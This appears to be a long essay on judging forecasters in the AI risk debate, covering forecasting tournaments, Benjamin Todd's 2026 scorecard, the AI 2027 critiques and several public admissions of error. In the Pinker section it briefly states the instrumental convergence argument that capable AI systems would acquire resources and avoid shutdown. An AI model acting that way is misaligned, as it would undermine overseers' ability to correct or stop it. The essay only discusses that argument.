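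Forecasters' behaviour predicted their accuracy much better than tests and questionnaires did. Judging by the number of forecasts per question, the odds are about 2 to 1 that, of two people, the one who revises more often is more accurate. Mellers and colleagues found a correlation of 0.31 with accuracy when they combined all their tests and questionnaires, and 0.54 when they used only how often people revised and how long they deliberated.

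This is encouraging for anyone judging public figures, who don't publish their questionnaire scores but do revise their views in public. But the result partly reflects diligence. People who keep returning to a question learn more as the deadline approaches, and when Mellers and colleagues scored only first forecasts, the advantage of frequent revisers disappeared. Frequent revision was a sign that people kept up with events, rather than that they had better foresight at the start.

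### Frequent, small revisions

Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, measured how often people revised their forecasts separately from how far they moved them. They studied 515 forecasters who worked alone on 481 questions over all four years of the tournament. They split each person's questions randomly in half, measured these habits on one half and accuracy on the other, and repeated this 50 times.

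The average forecaster made two forecasts per question and changed the estimate by 20 percentage points at each revision. Superforecasters made about five forecasts and changed theirs by 11 points. Atanasov and colleagues divided the 515 forecasters into four groups by how often and how much they revised. Those who made frequent, small revisions were more accurate than those who made rare, large ones, with Brier scores of 0.146 and 0.216 (halved from the paper's 0-to-2 scale to match the usual form). Forecasters who often re-entered the same number did slightly worse than others. After accounting for these habits and intelligence, the researchers could not detect any further contribution from the open-mindedness questionnaire to predicting accuracy.

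People who made small revisions had better first forecasts and less to correct, so their accuracy is not a reason for others to change their minds more gently. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated the results as if everyone had revised their forecasts 30% less, accuracy fell by up to 4%. About 65% of the forecasters would have done better by making larger revisions.

The study does support a causal claim about training, because the researchers randomly assigned about half the forecasters to an hour's training in using historical frequencies, combining sources and responding to news. Training improved accuracy by 8 to 10% a season. Trained forecasters also made 12% smaller revisions, which the researchers estimated accounted for 29% of the improvement.

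Small forecast revisions suit a world that changes gradually. Atanasov and colleagues caution that their finding may not hold where one event can transform the outlook, as in professional sport or clinical drug trials, although they found similar patterns on questions where the status quo did change. AI has had several such events. A commentator who shortens a timeline by five years after a startling result may be responding properly, but a reader who applied the tournament finding mechanically would mark that person down.

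### The tournament on threats to humanity

None of those questions concerned extinction. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to test forecasters on such risks. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts went through four stages of forecasting and discussion, with rewards for accuracy and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

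The two groups ended far apart on AI. Longterm Wiki, a reference site, lists the median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 as 3% among experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. Superforecasters earn that title through accurate forecasting records, which tend to go with open-minded habits, so a reader who trusted those habits would take the lower figure.

The Forecasting Research Institute later checked the questions that had known answers by mid-2025 and found that the experts had been more accurate than the superforecasters on AI. The four AI questions covered scores on MATH (competition problems), MMLU (broad knowledge) and QuALITY (reading long passages), and the gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The experts had given an average probability of 24.6% to the actual outcomes, and the superforecasters 9.7%. Both groups had expected much slower progress.

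Subject knowledge does not seem to explain why the experts did better than the superforecasters on AI, because they did worse on climate. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50. The actual price was $7.50. Experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The machines captured 0.01 million. The experts expected more technological change in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The median of everyone's forecasts was better than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation, a larger gain than a reader could have made by choosing either group.

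The most relevant result here is the institute's finding that short-run accuracy was not associated with any particular view of long-run risk. Open-mindedness is supposed to help by making people more accurate, so readers can't use a speaker's open-mindedness on those grounds to judge whether the speaker is right about catastrophe. The evidence could change in 2030, when more forecasting questions can be scored. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

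Participants in the tournament stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they could not revise them in response. In the earlier research, continuing to revise forecasts as news came in was the habit that best distinguished good forecasters.

*The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting* goes further, arguing that the long-range numbers look more like an opinion poll than like forecasts. Yet some long-range forecasts succeed. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, scored judgments that people had made in 1988 and 1997 about events 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not at predicting changes in national borders. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* puts figures on this,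 using the chance that a forecaster rated a case where the event happened as likelier than one where it didn't. A score of 0.5 is guesswork. On the spread of nuclear weapons over 25 years, specialists scored 0.97 and generalists 0.89, and the specialists' advantage was larger for forecasts that looked further ahead.

This result is evidence against treating general good judgment as a substitute for knowing the subject. But researchers had plenty of cases to score because nuclear programmes develop slowly and many countries could have had one, and neither condition holds for AI catastrophe.

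### Eighteen months of AI forecasts

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd compared recent predictions about AI with what had happened. He had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, he found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had done better but still underestimated it. Only the leaders of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, and only slightly. Someone who assumed that whatever these leaders promised within six months would take six to eighteen months would have done pretty well.

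Many of the figures come from LEAP, a panel through which the Forecasting Research Institute collects forecasts of AI progress from experts, superforecasters and the public. Todd joined it in August 2025.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
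| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026. Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

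Todd was more bullish than most of the panel on both tests, but his forecasts were still far too low. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd says events overall have moved at 70 to 90% of that scenario's pace, which makes it one of the most accurate forecasts.

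Mathematics produced the biggest surprise. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions with a million-dollar reward each. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of them in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. He had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was one of the few who predicted it, in July 2025. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

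Todd's list of his own errors is specific enough to be useful. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue, so he often forecast a point halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend held. He also gave too little weight to further acceleration and misread test scores. On a steady exponential trend, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, but he had treated it more like a rise from 10% to 12%. In mathematics, he had expected a wider gap than he found between solving hard problems with known answers and discovering something new. He says he corrected the errors about trends and scores by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then improved. His median forecast of $225 billion for the leading AI companies' revenue by the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

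The scorecard has weaknesses as evidence about the forecasters. Todd chose the items, and the result favours his side of the argument about timelines, though he also marks himself down. More seriously, most of the forecasts depended on whether the faster trend would last. Anyone who expected it to last did better on nearly every row, so the table is closer to one or two independent tests than to five. Someone who always expects technology to move quickly would have done well here and badly on the climate questions of 2022. The forecasters who expected slower progress were also right on an important point, since most of them, like Todd, correctly expected little effect on economic output or employment by now.

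Surprisingly, superforecasters still did about as badly as the public. One plausible reason is that the habits that helped them forecast politics misled them here. The Good Judgment Project's training encouraged people to start from how often things had happened before, which is a poor guide to a quantity that doubles every few months. Nobody has tested this explanation, and superforecasters may simply have known less about AI or spent less time on the questions.

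### How much weight the style deserves

A record of frequent, reasoned revision is some evidence that a person's predictions about the next year or two of AI will be accurate. The tournament figures suggest odds of up to 2 to 1 that the person with such a record will be the more accurate of two otherwise similar people, though the odds are probably lower in a field that advances in jumps. Knowledge of the subject deserves at least as much weight, because experts put two and a half times as much probability as superforecasters on the actual outcomes of the four AI questions of 2022.

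For catastrophe itself, the ratio should be close to 1. A good marker adds two percentage points if reliability is weakly linked to being right, but the 2022 tournament gives no sign of even that weak link. The scorecard doesn't show one either, since a person can be right about how fast AI improves and wrong about whether it will escape control. A more open-minded style among the people behind one figure is therefore not a good reason to prefer 0.38% to 3%, or the reverse.

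The research is more useful for noticing people who have stopped revising their views in response to events. A skeptic whose list of things AI can't do hasn't changed since 2022 should be able to account for AI's progress in mathematics since then, and a proponent who expected AI to have upended the job market by now should be able to say why it hasn't.

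## Answering the strongest critics

Elizabeth Anderson illustrates dialogic irrationality with a dialogue between a paleontologist and an evolution denialist. The paleontologist cites a line of fossils that runs from a four-legged hoofed animal called Sinonyx, through Pakicetus, Ambulocetus and others, to modern whales. Along the way the hind limbs disappear and the nostrils move from the front of the head to the top. The denialist ignores this evidence and repeats the original claim.

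Anderson then supposes that the denialist had said Ambulocetus and Rodhocetus can't be ancestors of whales because they were reptiles. That is false, but it has the form of an answer, because it addresses the evidence and gives a reason for rejecting it. So listeners can use this marker to identify a speaker who doesn't answer, but not to judge whether an answer is any good.

### How to check

Few public figures in the AI dispute repeat themselves as baldly as the denialist, so the check takes more work.

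1. Find the critic whom other critics cite most. A search for the speaker's best-known work together with "critique" or "response" usually turns up the same few names.
2. Find a reply, either by the speaker or by a colleague who worked on the same thing. Comments under a blog post, podcast debates and revised versions all count.
3. Compare the reply's account of the objection with the critic's own words, and ask whether the critic would accept it.
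4. Look for anything that changed, such as a number, a graph, or a claim that the speaker withdrew or narrowed. Speakers may have good reasons to change nothing, but then they should give them.

The philosopher Dan Williams gives a good example of the third step in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), an essay on responsible AI skepticism. He sets out the opposing view as three claims: that AI will soon do most of the work of improving AI, that this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any person, and that those systems will transform the world shortly afterwards. He links each claim to its proponents' own writing and separates what they say about AI's direction from what they say about its speed.

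### The AI Futures Project and titotal

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose members include Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. The scenario was supported partly by a model of when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler version of the model extends the upward trend in the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. The measurements come from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

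In June 2025 a blogger called titotal, a computational physicist who says he is not an AI expert, published a very long critique after working through the code. *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* praised its effort and detail. *The practical value of flawed models* also recommends reading the whole critique, although it disputes titotal's conclusion that people shouldn't base decisions on models like this one.

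One objection concerned a version of the trend to which the group gave a weight of about 45%. In this version, each doubling of task length takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second takes 4.05, and all the doublings that will ever happen take

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months.

AI would therefore reach tasks of unlimited length in under four years, even if it could manage only a nanosecond's work today. In its full reply, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, the group accepted the arithmetic but rejected the conclusion. If AI were that much weaker, it argued, its abilities would also be doubling more slowly, so nobody should change the starting point without also changing the doubling time. The group also said it should have given this version more weight, because an AI that beat people at tasks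 of every length would have no limit on task length, and a steady exponential trend never reaches that point.

Titotal also ran the model backwards and found it implied that AI tools in 2022 had made AI research slower than it would have been without AI. The group traced this to a bug. They had estimated that AI multiplied the speed of research by 1.1 at the start and would multiply it by 8.5 with a superhuman coder. To find the halfway value, the code took the geometric mean, √(1.1 × 8.5), or about 3.06. Lifland had meant to average only the gains above 1, which gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or about 1.87. Anyone with a calculator can confirm that the original code overstated the halfway speedup.

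A third complaint was that a graph the group had shared as its prediction did not come from the model. Lifland compared the graph with his own simulations and agreed that it didn't represent them.

The group paid titotal $500. Fixing the bug alone made the forecast about nine months later. Together with fixes suggested by another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few of the group's own, it moved Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029 and cut the estimated chance of one by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. Kokotajlo and Lifland had first replied in a forum comment that the critique would not significantly move their median, but they later edited the comment to say that it might. Titotal also withdrew one accusation of falsehood and apologised for it.

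This exchange clearly passes all four steps, which is good evidence that the group takes objections seriously. It also shows that the original date deserved little confidence, since objections from two outsiders moved it by more than two years.

### "AI as Normal Technology" and *AI 2027*

Two weeks after *AI 2027* appeared, the Knight First Amendment Institute published an opposing view, *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan, who leads a research team at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its effects to be profound but gradual, because people and institutions take a long time to adopt a new technology, however capable it is. They also think people can control AI systems without first solving alignment, the problem of training AI to behave as people intend.

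The blogger Scott Alexander and colleagues replied for the *AI 2027* side a few months later in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. They disputed six of the essay's theses and quoted the essay at length on most of them. When they couldn't find a date when Narayanan and Kapoor expect their framework to stop applying, they guessed 50 to 100 years and said it was a guess.

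That looks like a fair restatement, but Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, said Alexander had mostly talked past them. One of their examples is easy to check. They had predicted that AI would not do much better than trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections. Alexander replied that evolution on the African savanna had no reason to push human forecasting to its limit, and that better tools had kept improving it since. But in a section of the original essay called "Human Ability Is Not Constrained by Biology", Narayanan and Kapoor attribute human abilities largely to tools, including AI. Alexander had quoted the prediction accurately but missed the premise behind it. Readers checking a restatement should also read what comes before the quoted passage.

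Narayanan and Kapoor declined to reply point by point because they expected to talk past Alexander in turn. This excuse, which anyone could use, would count against them if it were their whole reply. But they did answer the point Alexander cared about most, recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that speeds up its own development. They admitted they should have been more explicit about it, then argued that the main obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI lie outside the systems, so better design can't remove them. In a footnote they added that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement happens.

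Narayanan and Kapoor also gave a partial answer on how fast people are adopting AI. Alexander and his colleagues had cited a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor didn't discuss that study but argued that such figures are misleading. They pointed to an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors said they used AI, but the uses included transcribing notes. In 2024, only about 12% had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. A non-specialist can't easily tell which measure matters more, but can see that each side has given a reason.

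In November 2025 Narayanan, Kapoor and three *AI 2027* authors published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. The researcher Nicholas Carlini had brought them together and written the first draft, which they revised until all of them agreed that it represented their views. Some of them had earlier spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the next few years, and were surprised to find none. The statement lists eleven points of agreement, including that alignment is unsolved, that AI should not control critical systems, and that a secret burst of rapid AI progress would be dangerous. A joint text is better evidence than any rebuttal that each side's views have been described fairly, because both sides had to accept the description.

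Neither side gave way on the main question. On the *AI 2027* side, three people gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI, meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can, faster and more cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. But each side made a concession that critics can hold it to. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within a decade, their view will have failed or lost its use. The *AI 2027* side agreed that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI is close. By July 2026, Narayanan had moved the caveat about self-improvement out of the footnotes and into a conference keynote. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) said the framework holds "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern.

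But opponents can agree and still be wrong. Both sides expected AI to still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. Less than a year later, AI had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics.

### Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander

The psychologist Steven Pinker has argued for years that fears of AI catastrophe are misconceived. In September 2026 Alexander challenged him to a public debate. Pinker declined because he considered such debates confrontational and bad at finding the truth, and replied in writing. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) accepted that AI has real dangers, warned that "doomerism" might be counterproductive, and offered four arguments. The first was that people who fear catastrophe treat intelligence as a single quantity that can grow until it becomes omniscience. He wrote that any intelligent system is a mechanism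 that solves some problems and not others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

Ten days later Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, quoted this argument in full and answered it. He said he needed no theory of intelligence, only the fact that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3. He also said that nobody has a good reason to think progress will stop just short of human ability, and cited research that found a general factor of ability across animal species. By Alexander's account, Pinker doubted in 2019 that AI would become much more intelligent than it already was. In 2022 Pinker guessed that larger models would go on failing at very simple arithmetic problems, but GPT-4 could solve them. In 2023 he pointed out that AI couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and doubted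 that it would "improve exponentially".

Pinker does poorly at restating his opponents' arguments fairly. Alexander's argument doesn't involve omniscience. Commenters had made a similar complaint in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, a discussion of Pinker's 2022 exchange with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. They objected that he dismissed the idea of an AI developing "an alpha-male lust for domination". People who warn of AI catastrophe rely instead on instrumental convergence, the argument that almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to acquire resources and avoid being shut down. That argument may be wrong, but readers don't need to settle that to see that it doesn't depend on a lust for domination.

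Alexander's argument is also open to the objection that, even if intelligence is a single quantity, a very intelligent system might still have to learn slowly, by experiment. He and his colleagues had already replied to a version of this objection from Narayanan and Kapoor, who cited the two decades it took to develop self-driving cars. They said that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the delay came from the software's inefficient learning, which could improve. Alexander's tone was also much harsher than Pinker's, and he called Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable". Anderson thinks less of speakers who falsely accuse others of dishonesty, and readers should hold Alexander to that standard too, though he did give dates and sources for his charges.

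Pinker replied again seven weeks later, at much greater length, in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), an essay about intelligence, consciousness, altruism and rationality. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026) is a satirical verdict on the exchange, written in Rand's voice. It gives Pinker a point for treating intelligence as a mechanism, and another for calling Alexander's estimate of a 25 to 30% chance that AI kills everyone "moods with decimal points". Robbins also notes that both men agree that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it.

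Pinker behaved far better than the fossil denialist, writing two long replies to a named critic who had insulted him. It is harder to find any change in his position. He had accepted that the dangers were real before Alexander's letter appeared, so that wasn't a concession to it, and he still holds his original view of intelligence as a mechanism. Keeping his position is no fault if he has dealt with the statements from 2019, 2022 and 2023. Explaining why AI went on to do what he had doubted would answer them, even if Alexander rejected the explanation, but repeating that intelligence is a mechanism would not.

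### Where the marker breaks

Prominent people receive far more criticism than they can answer, and much of it is bad. Suppose reliable experts answer 5% of all their critics and unreliable ones answer 4%. If an expert doesn't answer a critic picked at random, the odds that the expert is reliable are multiplied by 0.95/0.96, or about 0.99, so they barely change. The earlier example, in which silence cut even odds to 4 to 7, is plausible only for a critic everyone in the dispute has heard of. So readers should count silence against a speaker only when the critic is well known, nobody has replied on the speaker's behalf, and enough time has passed. Titotal asked readers to give the AI Futures Project time to respond, and the project's full reply took six months.

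A fluent reply can also be wrong, as the one about reptiles was. The best way to find out is to follow the argument for another round. The paleontologist would point out that Ambulocetus was a mammal, and the denialist would have to answer that or drop the claim. A change of position is harder to fake than fluency, because moving a published forecast by two years is embarrassing.

But a forecast changed for good reasons can still end up further from the truth. Todd estimates that events have run only a little behind *AI 2027*. Tadepalli (2026), who disagrees with the group's latest forecast, reports in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that it again has AI becoming superhuman at AI research in 2027. Titotal, who offered no forecast of his own, found real errors in how the group reached its original date. Those errors don't show that the date was wrong, and it may still turn out closer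 than the corrected one.

The hardest problem is identifying the strongest critic. Levy would say that this takes the expertise a non-specialist lacks, and citation counts only partly solve it, because people cite critics for being famous and copy one another's references. Credentials would not have helped anyone identify titotal, a pseudonymous physicist from outside the field. The best clues came from people with no interest in promoting him. A reader who rejected his conclusion still recommended his critique, and the group he criticized paid him for it.

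It also matters how much the critic disagrees. In November 2026 Kokotajlo debated the researcher Ege Erdil on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Erdil put the chance of AI surpassing every human expert before 2029 at around 20%, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Both thought either figure called for urgent planning, so the debate doesn't show how Kokotajlo answers people who consider the danger negligible. A reader who is still unsure who the strongest critic is can check two or three of the most likely candidates. A speaker who has answered none of them fails, whichever of them is the strongest.

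## Admitting mistakes in public

Sometimes a critic shows that a speaker was wrong, and sometimes events do. Either way, a non-specialist can look up what the speaker did next. A useful admission has four parts:

1. the original claim, as the speaker made it, with its date;
2. what happened instead;
3. why the reasoning behind the claim failed;
4. what the speaker now believes differently.

The first part stops the speaker from swapping the claim for one that is easier to excuse. The third matters most for deciding whether to trust the person's next forecast, because a bad method will keep producing errors and bad luck won't. The fourth gives readers something new to check.

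In November 2026, the news site Defense One published *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026), which reported that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as the following year. Readers cannot judge the admission in the headline without knowing whose forecast was wrong, by how much and why.

### The excuses Tetlock collected

When Philip Tetlock questioned political experts again after the events they had forecast, most of those who had been wrong offered explanations instead of seriously revising their beliefs. A New Yorker review of his work, which Big Think quotes, lists the usual ones: their timing was off, an improbable event had blindsided them, they were almost right, or they were wrong for the right reasons.

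The first excuse is that the forecast was right but early. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) describes it as the claim that the event "will happen eventually". That may be true, but a forecast with no deadline can't be proved wrong. The excuse becomes respectable once the speaker gives a new date. Geoffrey Hinton's account of his forecast about radiologists, discussed below, comes close to this excuse.

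Other experts said that the event almost happened. Some who had predicted in 1988 that the Soviet Communist Party would become more authoritarian over the next five years pointed to the hardliners' coup of 1991, which they thought had nearly succeeded. A proponent whose predicted disaster doesn't happen could say the same about any incident that engineers stopped in time.

Blaming an outside shock is harder to judge. Experts who had expected white minority rule to last in South Africa tended to say that it would have, but for two exceptional people, F. W. de Klerk and Nelson Mandela. The nearest AI example is a 2026 reply on the AI Futures Project's blog. It says that *AI 2027* overestimated how much AI was speeding up research in early 2025 because METR had not yet published a study showing that AI tools slowed programmers down, and that this arguably makes the grading of the scenario unfairly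 harsh. But whereas Mandela changed events, the study measured something that was already true when the group wrote, so the original estimate was too high, as the reply also admits.

The last excuse is that the error was the safer one to make, or, in the Long Now Foundation's summary of Tetlock's talk, "the right mistake to make under the circumstances". Both sides of the AI dispute can use it. A proponent can say that warning too early does less harm than warning too late, and a skeptic can say that false alarms lead to bad laws. These may be good reasons for a policy, but they don't justify having stated the wrong probability.

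Tetlock did not treat every such defence as bias. A sound forecast of 90% will sometimes fail, and the forecaster can then truthfully say that something improbable happened. But he found that the more confident experts had been, the more of these defences they used. Experts who did without them lowered their confidence after a failed prediction, while those who relied on them heavily did not. So even a defensible excuse is a sign that the speaker's next forecast may repeat the mistake.

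### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 Hinton told a conference in Toronto that "People should stop training radiologists now". According to The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025), he thought it "just completely obvious" that AI would outperform radiologists within five years. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in Fortune that he allowed ten years at most. Both deadlines have passed.

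AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks the forecast as missed because the number of US radiologists rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, from 30,723 to 36,024. The Mayo Clinic's staff of radiologists grew by 55% from 2016, to 400, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. These figures refute the advice to stop training people more directly than they refute the claim about AI's skill, because employment can grow even as the software improves. One Mayo radiologist, for example, still has her job after helping to develop an AI tool that saves her 15 to 30 minutes on each kidney image.

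Hinton conceded the error in an email to the New York Times in May 2025. According to the newspaper's paraphrase, reproduced in New Savanna (2025), he said that he had spoken too broadly in 2016, had not made clear that he meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports his new prediction that AI and radiologists together will do most of the interpretation of medical images.

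This is a real admission that covers the claim, the outcome and the new belief, but it is weakest on the reasoning. Saying that he meant only image analysis explains his wording but not his advice to stop training radiologists, which makes sense only if they do little else. In the same article, David Autor, a labour economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, supplied the missing reason when he said that predictions that AI will take jobs often underestimate how complex people's work is. That lesson applies to any forecast of what will happen in the world that is based on what AI can do on a test, including many forecasts of catastrophe and of its absence.

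Hinton described his radiology forecast as "completely obvious", but he now calls any estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe a wild guess. The forecast is therefore better evidence against trusting his confident claims than against his tentative ones.

### Caplan's exam bet

The economist Bryan Caplan erred in the other direction. After ChatGPT earned a D on his autumn 2022 midterm in labour economics, he concluded that enthusiasm for AI looked like "mass hysteria". He reasoned that at least 95% of new technologies grossly overpromise and underdeliver. Matthew Barnett, then studying AI trends at the research group Epoch AI, bet against him. By 30 January 2029, Caplan would give an AI of Barnett's choosing one attempt at each of his six most recent midterms and grade it like any student. Barnett would win if it got an A on at least five.

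A bet like this settles the first two parts of an admission in advance, because both sides have agreed on the claim, the date and the judge. The result came early, when a reader gave the same midterm to GPT-4 three months later. Caplan, in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, reported "to my surprise and no small dismay" that it had scored 73 out of 100, which would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class. Barnett, in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, had graded a separate attempt and reached the same result. But he thought the margin was small and was not yet sure that GPT-4 could win him the bet.

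Caplan could have said that the margin was narrow, that it was one exam rather than five, or that nearly six years remained. He did suspect at first that his earlier blog post discussing the exam had got into the AI's training data, which would have given him another excuse. He dropped the idea when knowledgeable friends told him there was no new training data. He subtitled his post "When the answers change, I change my mind." The Guardian's *This economist won every bet he made on the future* (2023) describes how unusual it was for him to be losing a bet.

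The most likely fault in Caplan's reasoning was how he used the base rate. Even if 95% of new technologies disappoint, 5% don't, and a single D from an early version is weak evidence about which group AI belongs to. His test also measured only how well AI did on exams, so it didn't test his comparison of AI with other overhyped inventions.

A reader commenting on Caplan's blog asked whether the result would change his thinking about AI safety, and whether he would worry that safety research was at least five years behind if AI's abilities had arrived five years earlier than he expected. The question applies to almost every admission in this dispute. Faster progress doesn't necessarily make AI harder to control, but people whose optimism depended on having plenty of time have lost one reason for it and should say whether their other reasons are enough.

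### More admissions from both sides

Barnett has also been on the losing side of a bet, which he and the researcher Tamay Besiroglu made on longer AI timelines against people who expected rapid progress. In a comment on the prediction-market question *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, one of the two explains that he expects to lose because "my AI timelines were simply too long". He adds that he had not thought carefully about the milestones in the bet, and had not realised that, on past trends, they would lose unless progress slowed a great deal. That is an excellent third part, because anyone can now check whether his later forecasts start by extending the trend.

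Some skeptics have given up the reasoning behind their forecast as well as the forecast itself. The journalist Dylan Matthews, who dismissed the danger from AI when it was a new public issue, later admitted that he had not taken the idea seriously because it was weird, according to henryaj in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*. Weirdness is a poor test of a claim about the future, and a skeptic who has stopped using it should be better at judging other odd claims, about AI or anything else.

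Dan Williams made a different sort of concession in his essay on responsible AI skepticism. He wrote that the forecasting record on AI's abilities seems to favour the people he affectionately calls crazy over many of their critics. He cited a scenario of AI progress up to 2026 that Daniel Kokotajlo, a lead author of *AI 2027*, wrote in 2021 and that has held up surprisingly well. He also conceded that the skeptical arguments he knows of aren't conclusive, and he thinks they show at most that proponents are wrong about speed and scale. These are generous concessions, but he doesn't retract any earlier claim of his own, so readers can't use them to judge how he handles being wrong.

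Among proponents, Benjamin Todd's list of his own errors has all four parts, and so does the AI Futures Project's account of the bug that the blogger titotal found. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, goes further by grading herself on a schedule. On her blog Planned Obsolescence, she reviewed the predictions for the end of 2025 that she had registered on 13 December 2024. She had somewhat overestimated test scores and greatly underestimated AI companies' revenue, the opposite of the mistake people usually expect. On 14 January 2026 she published forecasts for the new year. The next month, with ten months of the year left, she wrote in Planned Obsolescence (2026) that her forecasts on software engineering already felt "much too conservative".

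The table scores five of these admissions.

| Speaker | Original claim | What happened | Why it failed | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | Yes: 2016, five to ten years | Yes | In part: he spoke too broadly | Yes: AI and radiologists together |
| Caplan | Yes: a bet with a deadline | Yes: an A in three months | In part: he ruled out leaked answers | Yes, on AI's ability |
| Bettor on longer timelines | Yes: a bet | Yes: he expects to lose | Yes: he ignored the trend | In part: shorter, with no new date |
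| Williams | No: his side's record, not his own | Yes | No | Yes: the remaining doubts concern speed and scale |
| AI Futures Project, on its bug | Yes: a published model | Yes: it overstated a speedup | Yes: it used the wrong average | Yes: a later median date |

Adding up the columns to rank the speakers would be a mistake, because the third column deserves more weight than the others and the admissions differ greatly in size. Hinton gave career advice to a profession, while the AI Futures Project corrected one step in a calculation.

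Readers should also look for the speaker's own account, because news reports sometimes describe a retreat that didn't happen. In January 2026 the Irish Examiner reported, in *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, that the *AI 2027* team had moved its date for AI that can code autonomously from 2027 to the early 2030s. Kokotajlo had written that the team's timelines were already longer than 2027 when the scenario appeared, and were now "a bit longer still". According to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed*, newspapers had compared the old mode, the single most likely year, with the new median, the date by which the chance reaches 50%.

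The most likely year in a forecast can differ widely from the median, the year by which the total chance passes 50%. Suppose someone gives 2027 a 20% chance, 2028 a 15% chance, 2029 and 2030 10% each, and later years the remaining 45%. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2030. A reporter who compared 2027 with 2030 would say the forecaster had pushed the date back three years, though the forecast had not changed.

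### Late admissions

In November 2026 METR published a report on how quickly AI was accelerating AI research, and many people shortened their timelines within days. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that timelines should be shorter but thought people should have changed them earlier. Many seemed to him to be "fixing their failure to update previously", since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same acceleration for months.

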